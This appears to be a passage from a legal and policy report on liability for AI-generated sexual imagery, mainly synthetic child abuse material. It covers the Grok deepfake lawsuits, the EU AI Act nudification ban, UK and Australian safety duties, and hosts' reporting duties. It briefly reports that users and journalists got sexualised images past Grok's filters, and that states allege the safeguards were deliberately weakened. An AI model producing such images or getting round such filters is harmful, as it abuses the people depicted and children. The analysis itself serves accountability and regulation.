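The closest test of these theories is a group of American lawsuits over sexual images made with Grok. Musk's companies gave all users Grok's image generation and editing features in December 2025, and by January people were clearly using them to make sexualised pictures of others without consent (OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026)). Regulators in several countries opened investigations. The main private claimants all say that Grok altered images of them, so the cases concern deepfakes of real people.

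Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, negligence and unjust enrichment among her claims. The Verge reported that she also argues that Grok is a public nuisance and that Section 230 does not apply because Grok's output is "xAI's own creation". xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, alleging that she breached its terms of service by suing in New York. In August, it was still asking the Texas court to let that suit continue (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

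A proposed class action by women in California also began in January. The lead claimant says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had turned it into a revealing bikini picture (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). The claimants blame xAI for not filtering sexual and abusive material out of its training data. In late September, the judge refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

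Three teenagers from Tennessee filed another proposed class action in March under Masha's Law, California law and a federal trafficking statute. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), say the class is limited to people who "had real images of themselves as minors altered by Grok". According to the complaint, another claimant's stepfather traded sexually explicit images online, and her lawyer says investigators told her the stepfather had used Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other AI models (Michigan Public, 2026).

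On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under their consumer protection laws, in the first state lawsuits against the company over Grok (Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about safety and deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users (Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Virginia says that for the companies, weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". If the states can prove these allegations, whether a particular picture showed a real child would matter little to their case.

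No court appears to have decided whether xAI is liable on any of these theories. Most would fail if Grok had produced only pictures of invented people:

| Legal theory | Who uses it | If the images showed nobody real |
|---|---|---|
| Masha's Law | Teenagers | Fails, except for people whose abuse images xAI knowingly used in training |
| Trafficking statute | Teenagers | Fails, because there is no trafficking victim |
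| Defective design and negligence | St. Clair | Fails unless the product injured someone else, such as a groomed child |
| Emotional distress | St. Clair | Fails for the same reason |
| Unjust enrichment | St. Clair | Fails, because xAI gained nothing at her expense |
| Public nuisance | St. Clair | Fails for most private claimants, but a state might still try it |
| California's unfair competition law | Teenagers | Fails unless the claimant lost money or property |
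| State consumer protection law | Virginia and Oregon | Could survive if the companies misled consumers about safeguards |

Even the states would have a harder case over fully synthetic images. The First Amendment limits civil penalties as well as criminal ones, so a state could not easily penalise a company for producing fictional images that are not obscene. It could penalise false advertising, but only if the company had made a sufficiently definite claim about safety. In *Bouck*, the judge held that Meta's terms of service imposed duties on users and did not promise that Meta would keep scams off its platforms. A court might likewise find that a standard ban on abuse images in xAI's terms does not promise that xAI will prevent them.

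However, a developer can try to enforce such a ban against a customer, as xAI has done by suing the South Carolina user. A breach of contract does not depend on whether the child in the picture exists.

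## Safety duties that regulators enforce against AI services

A law can require an AI company to take precautions, and a regulator can penalise the company for lacking them even if its model has not yet produced an unlawful image. Similarly, a food inspector can fine a restaurant for a filthy kitchen before any customer falls ill. The safety regulator does not need an injured claimant or proof that the developer wanted anyone to make an unlawful image.

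A safety duty covers the whole service for as long as the company offers it, whereas an offence usually concerns a particular image, and the prosecutor has to prove who made it and what that person knew. A company breaches the duty if its precautions are inadequate, even if it sincerely opposed misuse. The duty also need not depend on the user's guilt. A country can require a developer to prevent something that users may lawfully do, even though the developer cannot be an accomplice to a lawful act.

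Companies face uncertainty because legislators tend to write these duties with words like "reasonable" and "adequate". The penalties are mostly fines, which go to the state rather than to victims, and orders to change the product.

The EU and Australia impose safety duties on AI image generators. The United Kingdom imposes them on only some generators, and the United States and Japan have very few such duties.

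### The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of AI practices outright. The original list did not include sexual images, and the Commission did not propose adding them in its November 2025 package of simplifying amendments. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council added a ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated CSAM to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the Parliament added one focused on intimate images made without consent. The two institutions reached a deal in May and adopted it in July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

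The amendment prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of two kinds of AI system:

- Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".
- Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate "material or performance" within the 2011 directive's definitions of child pornography and pornographic performance, "except where a 'without right' defence applies under national law".

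A further paragraph narrows these words, which alone would ban nearly every powerful image model, since most could produce such material in some circumstances. A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name, breaks the rule in only two situations. In the first, producing the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", which users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

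The ban also applies to deployers, but only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A business that uses a poorly protected image generator for advertisements does not breach the ban, even if the generator's provider does. The AI Act does not treat people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers, so the ban does not apply to them, though national criminal law may.

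The ban covers fully synthetic images of children. The 2011 directive left some doubt about whether its term "realistic images" included invented children. The new regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, remove most of that doubt by referring to "wholly or partially synthetic material". Recitals do not create obligations, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do.

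| What the system makes | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Photorealistic sexual image of an invented child | Yes |
| Obvious sexual cartoon of a child | Generally not |
| Realistic sexual deepfake of an adult who has not consented | Yes |
| Photorealistic sexual image of an invented adult | No |

The scope may grow when the recast directive replaces the 2011 one. References to the old definitions will normally become references to the new ones, which seem likely to cover avatars and other representations.

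The ban also appears to require safeguards against some images that users may lawfully make. The 2011 directive lets countries exempt private use, but that exemption is separate from the "without right" defence, which concerns matters such as police work. A provider in a country with the exemption would therefore still have to stop its system from producing these images.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

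The regulation does not require a perfect filter. According to its recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards that need no significant technical modification. The recitals suggest these measures, among others:

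- removing unsuitable material from the training data
- training the model to refuse requests
- checking both the request and the resulting image
- restricting how people may use the system
- detecting abusive accounts and acting on reports

In *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers of image, video and audio models to prioritise filtering training data and using classifiers on inputs and outputs. It also stresses that the ban covers general-purpose services without reasonable safeguards, as well as purpose-built nudification apps.

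Suppose a company's image service blocks obvious requests, but a persistent user finds a way to obtain one unlawful picture. The company has probably not broken the rule if its filters were state of the art and it fixes the weakness after learning of it. If the company leaves the weakness open after several reports, the outcome has become foreseeable and reproducible, and the failure to fix it counts against the company. Prosecutors would have to show that the company in the earlier example, which ignored a charity's warnings, intended or believed something about its users, whereas the EU regulator would mainly have to show that the filters no longer worked.

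A company that sells pornography of fictional adults can also stay within the law, because the ban does not cover those images. But its AI system can foreseeably produce sexual images of children too, so it needs safeguards that reliably distinguish adults from children, which is technically harder than refusing all sexual requests.

The word "demonstrably" implies that a provider should keep evidence of how well its safeguards perform. The obvious way to gather it is to test the model, but testers could create unlawful images in the process.

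Open-weight releases are the hardest case, because the provider cannot update copies that people already hold. The regulation therefore requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases as an example. If someone retrains an open model to produce abuse images, that should count as a significant technical modification, and the original provider is not responsible for those. Switching off a safeguard that any user can disable is different, because it modifies very little. Developers of open models therefore have a reason to build protection into the weights, through their choice of training data and through refusal training.

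Developers that publish only a model's weights may also argue that the ban does not apply to them, because it covers AI systems and they have supplied only a model. Under the AI Act, a system includes components beyond the model, such as a user interface. The recitals expressly discuss open-source releases, so legislators clearly meant the ban to reach some of them, but the argument might succeed for a file that people cannot use without building software around it.

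### Enforcement of the EU ban, and objections to it

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act caps fines at the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, a weak deterrent if its whole product is an abusive generator. National criminal law matters more for such businesses, especially once member states adopt the recast directive's offence on abuse-image generators.

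The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises AI systems that are built on a general-purpose model from the same company or that form part of a very large online platform. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office can order a company to open its systems for examination, inspect its premises, make its promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties if the company refuses to comply. The Office has five years after an infringement ends to find the company in breach and fine it.

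EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real. But it says legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, since the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The timetable partly supports this complaint. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers must comply for at least five weeks without final guidance on what "adequate" means.

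EDRi also objects that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. The recast directive should partly close this gap by making it a crime to design a system for generating abuse images, wherever the customers are. But it would not stop a European company from selling customers outside the EU a general-purpose generator with poor safeguards.

### The chatbot gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

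Britain has no law that requires every image generator to have safeguards. Its Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services according to what users can do on them. Social networks and other services where users share content with one another must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Search engines have similar duties, and services that publish pornography must check users' ages. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

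Where the Act applies, it makes no difference whether the child in a picture exists. The priority offences, which services must work hardest to prevent, include those on pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. They also include the older offence on extreme pornography, which covers some images of fictional adults. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds its new pornography offences to the list, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

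The gap arises because many people use AI alone. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

1. Users can interact only with the chatbot, not with one another.
2. It does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
3. It does not generate pornographic content.

An image generator with a public gallery is therefore likely to have duties over illegal content, while the same generator without one may have none if it shows each picture only to the person who requested it. A social network has to deal with the picture only after it has been generated and the user has posted it there.

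The condition about pornography closes only part of the gap. A generator that produces pornography must use age checks to keep children out, but this duty does not require it to prevent adults from generating illegal images. Ofcom's investigation of Novi, which runs an AI companion chatbot, concerns only whether the company complied with the age-check rules, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*.

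Parliament responded in the 2026 Act by letting ministers make regulations, rather than by writing a new duty itself. According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, ministers can use this power to reduce the risk of harm from "illegal AI-generated content" and from people using AI services to commit priority offences. They could make any internet service that can produce AI-generated content subject to many of the duties that social networks and search engines already have.

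This approach lets ministers respond to new products without waiting for another Act, but nobody yet knows what the duties will be. Osborne Clarke's assessment was that the power had only laid the groundwork at the start of June 2026, and it is unclear whether ministers have used it since. The definition of an AI service also refers to internet services, so it would not naturally cover a model that someone runs on their own computer.

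### Australia: detailed standards and a plan to replace them

Australia already has rules written specifically for AI generators. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, rejected a code the industry had drafted and wrote a binding standard instead, which took effect in December 2024. The standard covers many kinds of websites and apps, and has special provisions for "high impact" generative AI services and for platforms that distribute models.

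A high-impact service is one that lets users generate material and could produce sexually explicit or other very strong content. Services whose controls make that risk immaterial are meant to be excluded, which rewards companies for building good safeguards from the start. High-impact services must regularly review and test their models for the risk that people will use them to generate child sexual exploitation material, and must reduce any risk they find. The Australian definition of that material includes people who merely appear to be under 18, so the duty applies to fully synthetic images.

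Platforms that distribute models do not control what happens after a download, so their duties concern the terms on which people upload and share models, and how the platform responds to breaches. In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face, the best-known of these platforms, had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about Australians misusing models from the site. Account holders must now take steps to prevent people from using their models to generate child sexual exploitation material, and Hugging Face must enforce that rule when it learns of a breach. This is one of the few examples of a regulator changing how developers release open-weight models.

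The standard has also affected purpose-built services. In September 2025, eSafety formally warned a British company whose nudification sites Australians were visiting about 100,000 times a month. The company blocked Australian users within about two months. The case concerned fake images of real schoolchildren, but the same duty would have applied to images of invented children. The maximum penalty for a company is A$49.5 million.

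The Australian Government now wants to replace the codes and standards with one general duty. Its draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, released for exposure and dated 8 September 2026, would require anyone responsible for an online service to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". That duty includes protecting people in Australia from seriously harmful material, such as depictions of child sexual abuse. The draft expressly covers services that let users generate material with AI and share it through other online services.

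What is reasonably practicable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the company knew or should have known, and which precautions were available. Cost matters too, but the test in the draft is whether it is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. That wording comes from workplace safety law and favours precaution. A company could not refuse to install a filter just because it would cost slightly more than the harm it was likely to prevent.

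Each provider would also have to write a risk assessment of its service at least once a year and before any change that could create new risks. It would have to keep each assessment for six years and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request. A company that added image editing to a chatbot without first considering how people might misuse it would be in breach even if no one had yet made an image.

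The maximum penalty would be 60,000 penalty units. Courts can multiply such penalties by five for companies, to roughly A$100 million, about twice the present maximum.

A general duty adapts more easily to new technology but gives developers less detail about what they must do. The current standard requires generative AI services to test their models, while the proposed duty doesn't mention testing or training data. The commissioner could restore some of that detail through guidelines and extra requirements for risk assessments. But guidelines are not binding, so a court might have to decide whether a company should have tested its model.

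A separate part of the draft would let eSafety order app stores and search engines to remove apps and websites that people mainly use to generate "fake nude material", normally within 24 hours. The general duty would start a year after the bill became law, so it could not apply before late 2027.

### The United States and Japan

No US federal law requires the developer of an image model to prevent it from generating unlawful images. Online services must report apparent child pornography to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, but they do not have to look for it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce that duty since May 2026. The request must come from or on behalf of an identifiable person in the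 image, so the duty does not apply to an image that depicts no real person.

Some states have gone further, but only for particular products or users. California, for example, requires companies that run companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users the companies know are minors. Because the law protects the user who sees the image, it applies whether or not the image depicts a real person.

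The First Amendment would make an American version of the EU ban difficult. A state could probably require safeguards against obscene images, since nobody has a right to distribute them. It would struggle to require safeguards against photorealistic but non-obscene images of invented children, because the Supreme Court protected such images in 2002. A developer might also argue that choosing what its model will produce is protected expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of articles.

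Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, is mainly meant to encourage the development and use of AI. It created a national AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires businesses to cooperate with government policy. If improper use of AI infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and give businesses guidance or advice. But the Act does not require image generators to have safeguards and contains no penalties.

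Companies may still follow official advice to protect their reputation or avoid stricter legislation. But the Act focuses on rights, so it does not easily apply to images of invented people, whose creation infringes nobody's rights. In November 2026, a government panel outlined amendments that would introduce penalties but apparently include no provision aimed at sexual images.

### How regulators responded to Grok

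The main test of these powers began in January 2026, after X users had started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Several regulators acted within weeks:

| Regulator | First steps in 2026 | Legal basis | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Contacted X on 5 January; opened an investigation on 12 January | Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February | Data protection law | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
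| European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents on 8 January; opened proceedings on 26 January | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Opened an inquiry on 17 February | EU data protection law | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| eSafety (Australia) | Questioned X in early January | Online Safety Act 2021 | A$49.5 million |
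| Attorney general of California | Opened an investigation on 14 January; demanded on 16 January that xAI stop | State laws on deepfakes, CSAM and unfair competition | Depends on the law |
| Cabinet Office (Japan) | Announced an inquiry on 16 January | Request for voluntary improvements | None |

Ofcom moved quickly at first, giving X four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*, and opening a formal investigation three days after the deadline. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* cites reports that people were using Grok on X to generate and share material that might amount to intimate image abuse, child sexual abuse material, or pornography accessible to children.

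Three weeks later, Ofcom announced that its investigation did not include xAI, because the Act restricted its ability to examine how standalone chatbots create illegal images, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading on the social network, but not whether xAI should have built Grok differently. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate xAI only over its use of personal data, so it would have no grounds to do so if neither the images nor the training data involved real people.

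In February and March, Ofcom's researchers audited X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert (2026)). The investigation was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. The commitments X had given Ofcom in May concerned hate and terrorist content, not Grok. The law firm CMS had warned early on that a provisional decision was a few months away (*Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*). Nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom had apparently not issued one.

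Part of the delay comes from legal safeguards. Before making a final decision, Ofcom has to gather evidence, send the company any provisional decision against it and give it a full opportunity to reply. A company that could be fined up to 10% of its revenue has good reason to insist on each step.

X changed its product much sooner. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's account on the social network to paying subscribers, although people could still use the standalone app for free. British ministers objected that this merely turned an abusive feature into a premium one. On 14 January X announced that it would stop everyone from using that account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, and would block users from generating similar images where they are illegal. Journalists who tested Grok over the following weeks could still sometimes get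 sexualised images of people, even after telling the chatbot that those people had not consented.

The company made these changes before any regulator had fined it over Grok. Public investigations probably contributed, as did political outrage, the risk of losing advertisers, and decisions by Indonesia and Malaysia to block Grok on 10 and 11 January. It is impossible to say how much each mattered, but the speed of the response suggests that a company may care more about losing access to a market within days than about a possible fine years later.

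The Grok case is much weaker evidence about images that depict no real person. All the restrictions X announced, and most of the complaints, concerned pictures of real people. In Australia, eSafety found that the images of children in the first complaints it assessed did not meet the legal threshold for child sexual exploitation material, so it did not order X to remove them. No regulator appears to have tested whether Grok had adequate safeguards against generating images of invented children.

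The EU ban would make such a test possible. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the office's authority should cover both Grok's standalone app and the version on X. The office could examine how xAI trained the model and demand better safeguards, even if every child in the images was invented. British law would still treat the two versions of Grok differently unless ministers have used their new power.

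## Liability of those who host models and images

People who make unlawful images often post them on websites that had no part in making them, and they may have downloaded the model from another site where a stranger had uploaded it. Broadly, in all five legal systems, a company that runs either kind of site is not liable for an unlawful file it does not know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the file and fails to act.

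This rule is a compromise. A large host receives far more uploads than its staff could examine, and making it liable for all of them would push it to turn most users away, but removing one file after a warning takes little effort.

In countries with an appearance test, the rule on host liability works well for images because a moderator can look at a picture and judge it much as a jury would. Under Japan's real-child test, a moderator may not be able to tell whether the child pornography law applies, because a photorealistic picture does not show whether the child exists. Model files are harder to judge in all these countries, because a moderator who opens one sees only numbers.

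### Carrying, caching and storing under British law

The UK offence on purpose-built generators, section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, covers information in electronic form. A model file can therefore be the unlawful item even if nobody has yet made an image with it. Section 46B, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds alongside it, protects internet services that handle such files for other people. It treats three activities differently:

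| Activity | Example | Conditions for the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | A broadband company transmits a file | It does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the contents |
| Caching | A network keeps a temporary copy to speed up later downloads | It does not change the file, follows any conditions on access, and promptly deletes the copy once it knows that the original is gone or that a court or authority has ordered its removal |
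| Storing | A repository keeps a model that a user uploaded | It did not know what the file was at the time of the upload, and promptly removes it or blocks access on finding out |

The exemption for storing files is the only one that depends on whether the company knows that the file is an abuse-image generator. A broadband company keeps its exemption regardless of what it knows, because it does not control what its customers send.

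The storing exemption is more generous than the defence available to an individual. Someone who possesses a generator must prove that he had no cause to suspect what it was, whereas a host keeps its exemption unless it knew, even if it had grounds for suspicion. But a host that deliberately shuts its eyes to the obvious risks losing the exemption, because English courts generally treat this as knowledge.

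The exemption does not apply if the user who supplied the file was acting under the host's authority or control. It also covers only storage. Some repositories let visitors run a model on the site's own servers, and a court might well decide that this is supplying a service rather than storing a file.

Section 46B does not define "promptly" or specify when a complaint gives a host knowledge. An emailed complaint that a file is an abuse generator might be accurate, mistaken or malicious. A cautious host will probably block the file before investigating.

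Similar exemptions already protect hosts of unlawful images, but a host that finds one may also have to report it. Since 7 April 2026, services where users share content have had to register with the National Crime Agency and report any child abuse content they detect, unless they have already reported it (Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (CSEA Content Reporting by Regulated User-to-User Service Providers) Regulations 2026* (2026)). The duty covers pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, so it applies to images of invented children and to drawings. In November, the government announced that platforms would also have to remove users as soon as they share child sexual abuse material, and that pornography sites would have to use technology to find it (DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026)).

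The 2026 Act also gives platforms 48 hours from a valid report to remove intimate images shared without consent, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). That rule protects the people shown in the images, so it does not help against images that depict no real person.

### Running a service in order to facilitate abuse

These exemptions are for hosts that handle unlawful files unknowingly. Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is aimed at people who run a service because they want to help abusers. It makes it an offence to carry out any of these activities "with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse":

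- providing an internet service
- maintaining someone else's service, or helping to maintain it
- administering or moderating a service, or controlling access to its content
- facilitating the sharing of content on a service

The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, twice the maximum for supplying a purpose-built generator. Volunteers as well as owners can be guilty. A programmer who repairs a forum's software or a moderator who approves new members commits the offence if they intend to help the forum's users commit abuse offences. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, prosecutors have mostly charged such people with indecent-image offences, which do not always reflect how serious their role was.

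Schedule 10 to the Act lists the offences that count as exploitation and abuse. It presumably includes those on indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, since the factsheet describes the targets as sites used to share abuse imagery. If so, section 77 applies to a forum devoted to photorealistic images of children who do not exist. It should also apply to someone who runs a library of generators built for making such images so that visitors can make them.

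Section 77 could also close a gap in the rules on generators. The webpage the IWF found had links to models of 128 named victims. Whoever ran it may never have stored a model, but a person who publishes such links in order to help offenders is facilitating the sharing of content.

Section 77 requires intention, so knowledge alone is not enough for guilt. The factsheet might suggest otherwise, because it says providers will not be responsible if offenders use their service "without knowledge or intention" on the provider's part. A host that ignored repeated reports about a file would not automatically be guilty under the section, but it could lose its exemption for storing the file, and a jury might treat its inaction as evidence of intention.

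UK nationals and companies can commit the offence anywhere in the world. Foreigners who live in the UK, or move there later, are liable for what they did abroad only if it was also a crime where they did it. A Japanese citizen who ran a forum in Japan for drawings that were lawful there, and then moved to London, would not be guilty.

Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* was not in force on 25 August 2026. Section 255 does not bring it into force automatically, so ministers must set a date by regulations. It is unclear whether they have done so since.

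### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022 divides services in the same way as section 46B, but its exemptions apply to illegal content of every kind. A host is exempt until it actually knows about the content, and remains exempt if it then acts quickly. Content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so an obvious drawing of an invented child may be illegal in one EU country and lawful in another. Purpose-built generators should count as illegal content throughout the EU (except perhaps in Denmark) once member states have implemented the recast directive.

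Unlike section 46B, the Act specifies when a complaint gives a host knowledge. Hosts must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A precise and reasoned notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a photorealistic abuse image will usually meet this test. A notice alleging that someone made a model to generate abuse images may not, unless it includes evidence such as an advertisement by the model's uploader.

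The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2021 case about YouTube that a host does not lose its exemption from liability just because it knows in general that users post illegal material. But it can lose the exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge or control of particular content. The Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, and it protects hosts that voluntarily search for illegal content. Without that protection, a host might avoid searching, because anything it found could make it liable.

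In December 2025, the same court held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its data protection duties over an advertisement that falsely presented a real woman as offering sexual services. The ruling increases hosts' exposure to liability for deepfakes, but it does not cover images that depict no real person, because they contain no personal data.

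### What American hosts must report

US federal law has no general notice-and-removal rule for abuse images. Hosts' main protection is that the criminal offences require knowledge. A host that knows it is storing an unlawful image risks prosecution for possessing or distributing it. Section 230 can block state charges, so prosecutors would find it hard to use Tennessee's felony covering purpose-built generators against a repository that only stored a user's file.

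Hosts must also report apparent offences to NCMEC. Section 2258A of Title 18 requires providers to do so "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of them (Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*). A provider that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. Providers must preserve the reported material for a year.

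Whether the reporting duty covers a fully synthetic image depends on how realistic the image is. The statute covers apparent offences involving child pornography, which by definition includes computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. A photorealistic AI image is therefore reportable, but an obvious cartoon is not, even if it is obscene. An earlier version of the duty, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 13032*, expressly included section 1466A, the obscenity offence that covers cartoons, but the current list of offences appears to omit it. A repository that finds a purpose-built generator probably has nothing it must report unless the listing includes sample pictures, because a model file is not an image.

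Some photorealistic images of invented children are constitutionally protected because they are not obscene. A host has little reason to work out which, because it risks a fine if it fails to report but almost nothing if it reports too much. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn predicted in 2024 that platforms would report all such images and overload the reporting system.

NCMEC also sends its own notices asking companies to review and remove material. It issued more than 172,000 in 2025, and companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material (NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*). These figures cover all kinds of abuse material, so they do not show how quickly companies remove synthetic images.

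### What the AI-related reports contain

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 reports break down as follows:

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training data: Amazon's AI services | 1.1 million |
| Training data: other companies | More than 12,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise using an abuse file with AI, without a text request | More than 145,000 |
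| Users uploading a file and typing a request to try to generate abuse material | More than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | More than 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | More than 133,000 |

NCMEC's annual report lists more than 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made material, the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows. Most of these began with a file the user supplied, so many probably concern real children. Fully synthetic images are most likely among the 7,000 reports in the fifth row, less than 0.5% of all reports in the table, or among the unclear ones.

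People confused the training-data reports with reports of AI-made images partly because the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn pointed out in her letter that companies have ticked it for training data, text requests, uploads and finished images. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year technical overhaul, but that companies would still decide how much to disclose. Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its digital fingerprint. The company told Engadget it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make the reports useful (Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

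Companies other than Amazon also sent poor reports. NCMEC names 12 companies, including xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI, whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. It says reports from Amazon's AI services and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

Companies also often fail to identify synthetic material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000. A legal duty that depended on hosts recognising synthetic images would therefore work badly.

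### Australia and Japan

Australia's Criminal Code requires internet content hosts to report child abuse material to the federal police within a reasonable time. The duty applies once a host knows that people can use its service to access particular material and has reasonable grounds to believe that the material is child abuse material. Because the definition includes representations of people, the duty covers cartoons as well as photorealistic images. The eSafety Commissioner can also order a host to remove such material, normally within 24 hours. State laws cannot make hosts liable for content they did not know about.

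Japan's platform liability statute limits damages claims against platforms when users infringe someone's rights, and since April 2025 it has required the largest platforms to answer removal requests promptly. It has little bearing on an image of an invented person because such an image infringes nobody's rights.

In Japan, people who run a website can be criminally liable for obscene files they did not specifically know about. In 2021, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two men involved in running the video site FC2, where users had posted or streamed obscene videos. The men had not known about each video, but they knew that users were likely to post obscene ones and had encouraged them to post. A site that paid users to upload AI-made pornography could face a similar charge, even if the images showed no real people.

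### What model repositories have done

Repositories have responded mainly through their terms of use. Hugging Face tightened its terms after pressure from the Australian regulator. Civitai, a site for sharing image models and add-ons, already prohibited sexual content involving minors. In May 2025 it also banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies, which can cut off a site's income much faster than a court can. The new ban protects people whose likenesses others might copy, but does not affect generators that depict only invented children.

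Some companies have also made voluntary commitments. Amazon's listed commitments include a set of principles on generative AI and child abuse, developed with the child-protection charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Civitai adopted the same principles in 2024. Signatories agree to prohibit models that generate abuse material and to minimise how many of them they host. Taken literally, that would cover any model capable of producing such images, including many general-purpose ones. No repository appears to have published a count of the purpose-built generators it has removed, so it is hard to judge how well these policies work.

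Removing a general-purpose model affects lawful uses as well as unlawful ones. In August 2024, the AI company Runway withdrew its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, eight months after Thiel urged platforms to stop offering older versions. Runway gave no public explanation, and people who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

A host's main difficulty with purpose-built generators is recognising them, because it cannot tell from a model's parameters what the model is for. Comparing file fingerprints can find only exact copies of generators that someone has already identified. The most direct check would be to run the model, but that could mean creating unlawful images. Section 46B would not protect the host from a charge of making those images, because its exemptions and defences apply only to the offence concerning generators.

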